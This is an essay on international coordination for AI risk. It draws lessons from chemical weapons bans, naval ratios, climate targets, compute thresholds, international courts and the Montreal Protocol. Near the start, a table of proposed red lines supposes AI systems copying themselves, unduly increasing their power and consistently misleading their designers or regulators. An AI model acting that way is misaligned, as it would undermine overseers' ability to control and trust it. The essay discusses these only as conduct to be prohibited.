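The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 added inspectors. According to the campaign website Global Call for AI Red Lines, they oversaw the destruction of all the stockpiles that members declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. That total excludes any stockpiles that members did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and, as Wasil and colleagues report, used chemical weapons and failed to cooperate fully with the inspectors.

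### Red lines for AI

Campaigners have tried to establish similar prohibitions for AI, which they call red lines. These would ban particular capabilities or uses in all circumstances.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together prominent scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) reports that the group's 2023 statement recommended red lines that would "mandate immediate termination" of any AI system that crossed them, including all its copies. In March 2024, the group proposed five specific red lines at a meeting in Beijing, most of which contain a word whose meaning is open to dispute.

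| No AI system should... | Open to dispute |
|---|---|
| Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | How closely a person must supervise each step |
| Unduly increase its own power and influence | "Unduly" |
| Substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction | "Substantially" |
| Carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | "Serious" |
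| Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines | "Consistently" |

By Schelling's standard, several of these red lines are closer to "some gas" than to "no gas". The group's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would deal with such uncertainty by requiring developers to show, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. If the evidence is unclear, the developer would have to wait. But regulators must still decide how much evidence is enough, and regulators in rival countries may set different standards.

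The Global Call for AI Red Lines began on 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. Its launch statement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026, and the call itself added that the limits should be in operation by then, with robust enforcement. More than 200 people signed at first, including ten Nobel Prize winners and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* warned that the signatories faced an "uphill battle turning words into action".

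The campaign doesn't endorse any particular red lines. Its examples include bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, deploying AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and developing AI that people can't shut down immediately if they lose control of it. Leaving the list open made it easier for people with different worries to sign, but it gave governments a deadline without a specific rule to converge on. In the campaign's workshops, the same six areas of risk came up every time, including cyberattacks, loss of control and the safety of children. Participants who agree on which areas need red lines may still disagree about where to draw them.

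The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is closer to a complete ban. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed it. The ban would have no exceptions while it lasted, but governments would have to agree on what counts as superintelligence. They could also disagree about when to lift the ban, because the statement gives no measure of consensus or public support.

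### What governments had adopted by December 2026

In early December 2026, less than a month before the Global Call's deadline, governments had not reached the agreement it asked for. The campaign's own plan was more modest than its public demand. By the end of the year, the campaign hoped that the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or that a group of willing states would start negotiating a treaty.

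The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, and in 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a non-binding recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The United States and China have also said that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. These measures all concern how people use AI, and none of them forbids building a system with a dangerous capability.

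Newer statements were mostly about testing and oversight. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), but the United States and China did not. The developers promised to disclose known risks and to have a way to shut down their models, even during training, but the declaration doesn't specify what would oblige them to shut one down.

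Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that countries should urgently begin negotiating a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

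### "Shut it all down"

Some advocates of a halt to AI development argue that people can coordinate around "shut it all down" more easily than around any conditional rule. Ideas lose detail as they spread, so a large movement can rally only around a few words. Someone who hears a garbled version of "shut it all down" can work out the original. "Shut it all down if AI models show unprompted deception or seek power" is harder to reconstruct, and people would have to settle what counts as deception, who decides, and how much evidence they need. Each company can push for the definitions that suit it. Similarly, a limit on computing power requires people to agree on a number.

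The argument is persuasive for public campaigns but less so for treaties, because "it" in the slogan could mean all AI research or only the training of systems more capable than today's. Advocates of a halt have had to add definitions and computing thresholds when drafting treaties, so the slogan only postpones negotiation over these details.

A slogan also has to coordinate the people who would have to act on it. Supporters of a halt lose little by repeating a slogan, but a company that stops training loses revenue and perhaps its lead, so a memorable slogan is not enough to make a halt credible.

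Another short policy would allow only one organisation worldwide to develop AGI. Its supporters think it would be more popular than a shutdown because people would have to give up less, and that it would leave only a few decision-makers to persuade if the work ever had to stop. But those few would be running an enormous project and might not want to hear that it was dangerous.

An absolute ban can also be conditional on others joining, like the many treaties that take effect only once a set number of states have ratified them. Fortune (2026) described a July 2026 letter about slowing AI development that called for ways to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A ban on those terms would keep most of the simplicity of "shut it all down", and the first company to agree would not have to stop alone.

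### Three objections to absolute bans

Critics object, first, that nobody can say exactly where a dangerous capability begins. An AI model may be slightly better than last year's at designing a virus, and better still with the right tools, whereas an explosion is either nuclear or it isn't. One example on the Global Call for AI Red Lines website would forbid the uncontrolled release of AI agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. The same agent could cross that line one year and not the next because defenders had become faster. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is much clearer, but outsiders can't easily inspect another country's nuclear command system, so the ban would be hard to verify, as the Biological Weapons Convention is.

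The second objection is that AI has too many peaceful uses. Arms controllers could reject using nuclear explosions to dig canals or generate power underground because the world lost little by going without. A ban on all advanced AI would mean giving up medical research, software and much else, and governments would face constant pressure to make exceptions. The bans on chemical and biological weapons avoid this problem by leaving industry and medicine alone, but they therefore depend on judgments about purpose. Campaigners face a similar choice between banning a few uses of AI, which would sacrifice few benefits but leave much of the danger, and banning the building of superintelligence, which would cover more of the danger but require developers to give up what they are competing to build.

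The third objection is that too few countries may accept an absolute ban. Suppose that each country whose acceptance is necessary has a 70% chance of accepting an absolute ban and a 90% chance of accepting a looser rule. Once in force, the ban would have a 90% chance of lasting, and the looser rule only 50%. If two countries are necessary and they decide independently, the ban is slightly more likely to be accepted and last, by 44% to 41%. If four are necessary, the looser rule is more likely to be accepted and last, by 33% to 22%.

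Supporters of red lines reply that a ban can be worthwhile without the great powers. The Global Call for AI Red Lines website cites the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which smaller states and campaigners achieved although the largest military powers refused to join. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty. A country that gives up landmines spares its own civilians whatever other countries do, whereas a ban on superintelligence protects nobody if the United States or China builds it. Even the landmine treaty has weakened under threat. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, decided to leave it.

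More countries might join after a disaster. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global rules may be politically possible only in a crisis. The Geneva Protocol followed the gas attacks of the First World War, and the nuclear convention developed after Hiroshima. A frightened government would have little time to invent a rule and persuade others to adopt it, so it would probably turn to one they already knew. That gives campaigners a reason to work out precise red lines now, even if no major power is ready to accept them.

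## Numerical limits: warship ratios, climate targets and computing thresholds

Governments can't ban everything that is dangerous in large amounts. They wanted to keep their navies in the 1920s, they still burn fossil fuels, and many of them want more computing power for AI. In these cases they can only agree on how much to allow, which means choosing one number from many that might work.

Jaeger and Jaeger (2010), in *Three views of two degrees*, explain the choice of a numerical limit with the speed limit of 50 km/h in many European cities. A limit of 10 would make driving pointless and 100 would be too dangerous, but road safety gives little reason to prefer 50 to 47 or 53. People settle on 50 because it is round, so each can expect the others to think of it. Existing ratios and precedents have a similar advantage because parties can adopt a figure they already know without proving that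 it is the best one, whereas a new figure invites counter-proposals.

### Five, five, three

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they scrap many of their ships and, according to EBSCO's *Washington Disarmament Conference*, build no new battleships for ten years. He argued that each country should keep its existing share of naval strength. If they had instead debated how large a navy each country needed, they might never have finished.

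The American count, which included partly built ships, showed existing strength at roughly 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. Japanese experts preferred to leave out unfinished ships, which would have raised Japan's share. Japan asked for 10:10:7 and the US Navy wanted 10:10:5, so the final ratio of 5:5:3, or 10:10:6, was halfway between. The difference between 7 and 6 mattered to Japan's planners, who thought an attacking fleet had to be about 50% stronger than the defender. At 10:7, the American fleet would be 43% stronger than Japan's, and at 10:6 it would be 67% stronger.

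Bargaining power also influenced the result. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew that its delegation would accept 10:6 if pressed. In return, Japan kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, and the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of the Japanese delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan.

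The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also limited aircraft carriers, but it set no limit on the number of cruisers, only on their size (10,000 tons) and guns (eight inches). Navies soon began competing to build cruisers, many of them up to the size limit. A conference in 1927 failed to stop this, and the three largest naval powers did not agree on cruiser totals until 1930.

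The limits on battleships lasted about fourteen years. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so a country that saw a rival cheating would have had time to respond. But the ratio ranked Japan third, which many of its officers resented. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, its leaders had more use for a large navy and less interest in American goodwill. The ratio was still clear, but they no longer preferred it to an arms race. They demanded equality in 1934, gave notice that December that they would leave, and were free of the treaty at the end of 1936. The next year, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons; the treaty had allowed 35,000.

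### Two degrees

The economist William Nordhaus suggested a limit of 2°C on global warming almost in passing, in papers of 1975 and 1977. He reasoned that warming of more than two or three degrees would take the climate outside its range over the last several hundred thousand years. He called his own way of setting standards "deeply unsatisfactory". By 2010, as he told Carlo Jaeger, he had forgotten making the suggestion.

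Others later reached the same number by different routes. In 1990, an international advisory group described 2°C as a point beyond which the risk of grave damage would rise rapidly. In 1995, a council advising the German government started from the warmest average temperature of the last interglacial period, 16.1°C, and added a tolerance of half a degree to get 16.6°C. The global average was then 15.3°C, which left 1.3 degrees of further warming. Adding the 0.7 degrees of warming that had already occurred gave a limit of two degrees. A tolerance of 0.3 degrees would have given a limit of 1.8.

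European Union governments adopted the two-degree target in 1996, and the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 attributed it to "the scientific view", but Jaeger and Jaeger found that the UN's climate science panel had never discussed the target in its reports. Scientists treated the number as a political choice, although politicians took it for a scientific finding. Nordhaus had calculated that allowing about 3.5°C of warming would best balance costs and benefits. Jaeger and Jaeger conclude that neither a known catastrophe nor a cost-benefit calculation justifies exactly two degrees, and that people should value the target as a focal point.

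But a temperature target, unlike a speed limit, doesn't specify what each party must do. Governments need a rule for dividing emissions among countries, such as by population, wealth or past pollution, and each country prefers a different rule. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to cut their emissions by about 5% on average but had no means of enforcement. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, but each chose its own contribution. The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that a country faces no penalty for setting itself an easy target or for missing it. In 2025, the UN Environment Programme estimated that warming would reach 2.3 to 2.5°C even if every country kept its pledge.

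The target may still have led countries to pledge more than they otherwise would have. It was a focal point for what governments said they wanted, but it gave them little reason to expect the others to do their part.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A limit should be easier to keep if everyone knows that crossing it means disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students made non-binding proposals for the group total and non-binding pledges of their own contributions.

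If all ten students in a group gave 15 chips, each would pay €6, get €7.50 back and avoid the loss. The researchers called 15 "the obvious focal point", and 56% of the students gave exactly that. Eight of the ten groups avoided the catastrophe. In each of the other two, one person gave far less than promised.

In another version, the size of the loss was uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20, and all ten groups avoided it. When the threshold was uncertain instead, ranging from 100 to 200 chips, all ten groups suffered the catastrophe. Their members pledged an average of 15.8 chips each but gave only 7.7.

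The incentives explain most of this. Suppose a group is contributing enough to be safe wherever the threshold turns out to be. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and forgoes a return of €0.05, for a gain of €0.95. If the threshold is known, the missing chip costs that student €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the missing chip adds one percentage point to the risk of falling short, an expected loss of €0.15, so each student does better by holding it back. This is true whenever the range of possible thresholds is wider than about 16 chips (15 ÷ 0.95).

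Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on both sides of that point. Their figures for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 figures and seem to come from the same sessions.

| Where the threshold could be | Groups that made sure of avoiding catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
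|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 (the other six had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 (one had a 7% chance) | 18% |

With a range of 140 to 160, contributing an additional expensive chip cost a student €0.95 but reduced that student's own expected loss by only €0.75. It reduced the group's expected loss by €7.50. The students could easily have agreed on 160 as the safe total, but they had no reason to trust one another to contribute enough.

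Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, partly because even the smallest loss, €10, was more than the €5.25 a student could save by giving nothing. AI developers disagree by much more than a factor of two about how bad a disaster would be, and in the earlier examples such disagreement could determine which game they were playing.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it can cause a catastrophe, so these results are discouraging for attempts to restrain AI through fear of crossing a line. Even an uncertain threshold may help, since groups facing one cooperate more than groups facing none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. But Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threat of a natural catastrophe is too uncertain to deter anyone, countries have to add penalties of their own, as they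 did with the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

### One price instead of many quotas

Weitzman (2017), in *On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon*, blamed the failures of climate diplomacy partly on countries negotiating separate emissions quotas. A treaty among 190 countries would need 190 quotas, and every country wants a generous one for itself. He proposed that countries instead negotiate a single minimum price on carbon emissions, with each country collecting and keeping its own revenue.

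A common price also leads each country to prefer a higher price than it would set alone. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each ton of carbon that any of them cuts is worth $1 to every country. A country setting a price only for itself would choose $1 a ton, because it ignores the $9 of benefit to the others. If it were choosing a price for all ten, it would prefer $10, because the other nine would each match every ton it cut. Weitzman summed up the principle as "I will if you will" and called the effect a "countervailing force" against self-interest.

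Weitzman admitted that he could not rigorously defend his claim that one price is more salient than a set of quotas. A rule that every country must cut its emissions by 10% is also a single number with the same reciprocal effect, though it would cost some countries much more than others. Countries also differ in wealth and in how much warming would hurt them, so they would want different prices. Weitzman imagined a world assembly setting the price by majority vote, weighted by population, and conceded that this was futuristic. A country could also undo a carbon tax by quietly subsidising fuel, so a common price would still require monitoring and penalties.

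The argument also applies to AI. Governments could negotiate a separate allowance of chips for every country, or they could agree that any developer training a model above a certain size must meet the same requirements. The second approach needs only one number, and because the requirements would apply to everyone, a government that wants its rivals to be careful has a reason to accept strict ones itself.

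### Counting computation

Existing AI laws take the second approach, within one jurisdiction at a time. They measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. For most language models, a good estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The model uses about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust itself. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example from the European Commission's guidance: a model with 3.8 billion parameters that learns from 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² operations.

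A regulator can also estimate the total from the hardware. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, do about 10²⁵ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models. Estimates collected in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) suggest that it did so at the time. GPT-4 took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations and Gemini 1.5 about 5 × 10²⁵, while Claude 2 and the largest Llama 3 model then available took fewer than 10²⁵.

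In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level that probably no existing model had reached. The American threshold was meant for the next generation of models, and the European one for the current generation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept using its threshold.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
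|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft |
| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations, with further duties if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish information about the model's safety and report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety plan and report incidents |

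The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations therefore has extra duties in Europe but none under the state laws. The European duties also carry heavier penalties. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

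### How a fixed threshold wears away

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose that a model able to help design a biological weapon takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, five times the American threshold. If *r* is the yearly factor, the time until such a model falls below that threshold is

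log 5 / log *r* years.

To fall below the European threshold, the requirement has to shrink by a factor of 50.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time until below 10²⁶ | Time until below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 18 months | 3 years 7 months |
| 10-fold | 8 months | 1 year 8 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 11 months |

The model is just as dangerous after it crosses the threshold as it was before. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but *The Closing Window* warns that this stops working if a single consumer graphics card eventually becomes enough to train a dangerous model. A card doing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. If the same trends continued, that would be enough to train the model in this example after about eleven years at the slowest rate and three at the fastest.

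A fixed threshold also becomes too broad. *Certified Safe* (2024) points out that as computing power gets cheaper, more companies cross the threshold, including some whose models are no longer remarkable. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that observers in April expected tens of models to pass the European threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

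Competition can also move to what the threshold doesn't cover, as it moved to cruisers after 1922. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three ways to make AI more capable without a large training run. A developer can let a finished model compute for longer on each question, train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation.

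### Arbitrary, but shared

Critics say a threshold like this has little to do with danger. *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls 10²⁶ arbitrary and adds that most well-known commercial developers don't disclose how much computation they use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

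In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely. Developers can estimate the computation before training starts, outsiders can check it to some extent, and it correlates loosely with ability. Regulators need some threshold, but it makes little difference whether they choose 10²⁶ operations or 8 × 10²⁵. State legislators kept 10²⁶ after Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had used it, even though they could have chosen another number, which suggests that it had become a focal point.

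That addresses the objection to the exact figure, but not the objection that the figure becomes a less reliable guide to danger over time. A car travelling at 50 km/h is no more dangerous than it was last year, but a model trained with 10²⁵ operations may be more dangerous than one trained with the same number last year. An outdated threshold can do harm if people assume that every model below it is safe.

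Revising a focal number means reopening the argument that it settled. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. Governments could avoid repeated disputes by agreeing in advance on a formula, but they would first have to decide the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to catch a particular dangerous ability should fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to catch the leading models should rise with the largest training runs. Proposals to limit the speed of AI progress also need a number that keeps its meaning as methods change.

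Lawmakers could use a company's revenue instead, as California and New York partly do. Accountants already measure revenue, and a revenue threshold doesn't become outdated as algorithms improve. It also spares universities and small firms. But revenue doesn't measure what a model can do. A well-funded laboratory with no products, or a secret government project, could build the world's most dangerous model without any revenue.

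Capability thresholds, which apply to any model with a particular dangerous ability, track the actual danger most closely. But they are hard to converge on for the same reasons as many red lines, and a developer can't be sure whether a model has crossed one until after training and testing it.

Regulators can combine these measures. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using computation mainly to identify models that need further evaluation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every model above a computing threshold undergo independent tests for four dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control. He also proposed that the government be able to block any model that poses an unacceptable risk. The threshold would determine only which models are tested, and a dangerous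 model below it would escape testing unless the regulator could add it to the list of covered models, as the European Commission can on the basis of a model's abilities or number of users.

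## Institutions, courts and treaties that tell states what to expect of each other

Under any ban or numerical limit, cases eventually arise that the drafters did not foresee, and each side interprets the rule in its own favour. Within a country, a court can settle the dispute and the police can enforce the ruling. International courts and agencies have no police, yet states often follow their decisions.

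States may need a decision more than they need to win, which is one reason to follow an international body that cannot enforce its decisions. Suppose two countries want a common technical standard. Standard X is worth 3 to country A and 2 to country B, while standard Y is worth 2 to A and 3 to B. If they choose different standards, both get nothing. If each insists on its own favourite 60% of the time, they match only 48% of the time and average 1.2 each. Now suppose an international body with no powers announces X. If B expects A to follow the announcement, B gets 2 by following it too and nothing by refusing. B doesn't get the standard it prefers, but 2 is still more than the 1.2 it averaged before the announcement.

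*Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* lists several theorists who think law sometimes works this way, much as outsiders' recommendations did in the Hawk/Dove experiments. But if B could earn 2.5 by ignoring A and keeping its own rules, announcing X would achieve nothing. An institution without power can only choose among outcomes that all the parties prefer to no agreement.

### The European Court and a French liqueur

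The members of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, promised in 1957 to stop restricting imports from one another. But each kept its own rules about what shops could sell, and a rule about ingredients can keep out foreign goods as effectively as a quota. The governments tried to replace these national rules with common ones, which usually required all of them to agree. A directive on architects' qualifications took about 17 years.

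In 1976, German officials refused to let the supermarket company Rewe import the French blackcurrant liqueur Cassis de Dijon for sale, because it contained 15 to 20% alcohol and German law required at least 25%. The German government argued, among other things, that weak liqueurs could get people used to drinking. The European Court of Justice rejected this in 1979 and held that a drink sold lawfully in one member state should be allowed into the others, unless the importing country had a good reason to keep it out, such as public health. This principle soon covered other goods and became known as mutual recognition.

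*Ideas, Interests, and Institutions* (1993), by the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast, treats mutual recognition as a focal point. The governments all wanted a more open market, and many sets of rules could have given them one. But the treaty was too vague to show which national rules were legitimate and which were disguised protection, so a government could not tell whether its neighbours were cheating. The Court gave them a shared definition of cheating, and they built on it when they agreed in 1986 to complete a single market. Dafoe wanted an AI safety agency to play the same role by defining compliance.

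Powerful states may have got what they wanted anyway. Garrett himself had argued in 1992 that the rules of the single market reflected the preferences of the strongest members, especially France and Germany. Germany lost the liqueur case, but as the Community's largest exporter it stood to gain from mutual recognition. Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli disagreed, pointing to the Court's record of ruling against governments' wishes. Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier-Aitsahalia gave more credit to the European Commission, which turned a narrow ruling into a general policy in 1980 and forced governments to take a position on it.

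Garrett's argument shows that power limits the choices open to a court. Power would have made the Court irrelevant only if the strongest states had already agreed on a single rule, and their years of failed negotiation suggest that they hadn't. The European Court's own power is a better reason for caution. By 1979, national courts in the member states were already applying European law over national law, so states had reasons to follow the Court's rulings besides their prominence.

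### When states obey the World Court

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, is closer to a pure test of whether a court's rulings can influence states without being enforced. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2025) note in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* that the UN Security Council has the power to enforce the court's judgments but has never used it.

In *Adjudicating in anarchy*, Ginsburg and McAdams (2004) explain why states might comply with a court's rulings anyway. They start from the Hawk/Dove game, in which two sides want the same thing but would both rather avoid a fight. States that play it repeatedly develop conventions, such as letting the first possessor of a territory keep it. But two states may disagree about what counts as possession, or about who was there first. Each then insists on its claim because it expects the other to defer,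 and they end up in conflict. A court can create a focal point by settling which reading of the convention applies, or it can establish the facts.

One of their cases is the island of Palmas, between the Philippines and what is now Indonesia. The United States claimed it through Spain, which had discovered it, and the Netherlands claimed it because the Dutch had long exercised authority there. In 1928, the arbitrator, Max Huber, decided that exercising authority counted for more than discovery and awarded the island to the Netherlands. He couldn't force the United States to accept the ruling, but it did. A losing state also has a longer-term reason to comply, because a state that ignores rulings can't credibly offer to go to court over its next dispute.

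Ginsburg and McAdams also reviewed the ICJ's record. From 1947 to 2003, 39 disputes ended in clear compliance or clear non-compliance, and states complied in 25 of them, or 64%. The rate depended on how the dispute reached the court.

| Why the court could hear the dispute | Complied | Did not comply | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states agreed to submit that particular dispute | 12 | 2 | 86% |
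| An earlier treaty sent such disputes to the court | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Both states had accepted the court's authority in general | 4 | 6 | 40% |

This pattern fits the theory, since two states that jointly ask for a ruling presumably want a settlement. It also shows why compliance rates can mislead. If the losing state would have conceded without a ruling in 40 of 50 disputes, a court that had no effect would still have a compliance rate of 80%.

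Some of the successful cases were hard, though. Libya and Chad had fought for years over the Aouzou Strip, a piece of desert on their border. The court awarded all of it to Chad in February 1994, and Libyan troops had left by the end of May. Libya could have stayed, although its defeat by Chad in 1987 may have given it less hope of keeping the strip by force.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) does best with borders, where both sides usually gain from a definite line. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* covers 29 rulings by the ICJ and its predecessor up to May 2007. Both sides complied with 25, and with another three after a further appeal. The exception was a ruling on a dam project on the Danube. The court does much worse when it tells a government to stop fighting. The United States ignored a 1986 judgment against its attacks on Nicaragua,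 and Russia ignored a 2022 order to suspend its invasion of Ukraine.

States may be complying less with the court because its cases have become harder. Garay and colleagues cite one study in which full compliance with judgments fell from 80% between 1946 and 1987 to 60% between 1987 and 2004. Compliance with provisional measures, the court's emergency orders, has been around 50%, and has fallen as the court has taken on more controversial disputes. Garay and colleagues propose that any state be free to take countermeasures against a country that defies the court.

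A ruling might make such punishment easier to organise. In the *Courts as Coordinators* model, a ruling binds nobody and reveals no new information, but it can still coordinate enforcement by states that have no stake in the dispute. *Adjudicating over Anarchy* likewise argues that rulings can set off sanctions by others. This could help with the problem Chwe described, in which each country will punish an offender only if others do. But it requires countries that are willing to punish, and few would want to take on a great power.

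Even enemies can use a tribunal if they put up security first. After Iran released its American hostages in 1981, the two governments set up a tribunal in The Hague to settle their financial claims, with three American judges, three Iranians and three from other countries. The United States moved part of Iran's frozen assets into a foreign bank account that paid the successful American claims, so the tribunal did not have to rely on Iran's goodwill. The account worked much like the bond that Mengesha wants AI companies to post. The tribunal has dealt with nearly all of about 3,900 claims.

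States could use a similar body to decide whether a training run broke an AI agreement, if they all still wanted the agreement to last. The ICJ's record gives much less reason to think a court could persuade a government to give up a lead it considers decisive.

### The Montreal Protocol

States can also use a treaty to change the payoffs so that following it becomes worthwhile. The most successful example is the Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries signed in September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These gases, which manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light, a cause of skin cancer.

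The Montreal Protocol required members to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it by 20% by 1993 and by 50% by 1998. In 1990, members agreed to phase out CFCs entirely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had more time to meet the limits.

The Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members also agreed to restrict imports of products containing CFCs from non-members, so that a country that stayed out would find it harder to sell refrigerators abroad.

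The parties to the Montreal Protocol set up a fund in 1990 to help poorer countries pay to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. China and India had not joined the treaty, and either could have cancelled out much of what the others achieved. The fund started with $160 million for three years, with another $80 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The economist Scott Barrett, who later ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg, explains in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) how trade restrictions can make participation reinforce itself. Suppose there are 100 identical countries, and joining costs each of them 20 more than it gains from its own reduction in CFCs. Without trade restrictions, no country joins. Now suppose members stop trading with non-members, and losing a trading partner costs a country 1.

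| Other countries already in | Loss from staying out | Loss from joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99 + 20 = 119 | Stay out |
| 30 | 30 | 69 + 20 = 89 | Stay out |
| 59 | 59 | 40 + 20 = 60 | Stay out |
| 60 | 60 | 39 + 20 = 59 | Join |
| 90 | 90 | 9 + 20 = 29 | Join |

This is an assurance game with a tipping point at 60 countries. When few countries have joined, the restrictions mainly hurt the members. Once 60 have joined, every remaining country does better by joining, and each one that joins makes staying out worse for the rest. If a fund pays the full cost of joining for 20 countries, the tipping point falls to 50.

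The first countries to join a treaty still need some protection. In the example, a clause that delays the treaty until 61 countries have signed would mean that nobody loses by signing early. The Montreal Protocol had a similar clause. It was to take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The protocol used this condition to get past the tipping point and trade restrictions to keep countries in. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified it.

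The threat to restrict trade was also believable. Restricting trade usually hurts the country that does it, but here it protected members' manufacturers from competitors who could still use cheap CFCs.

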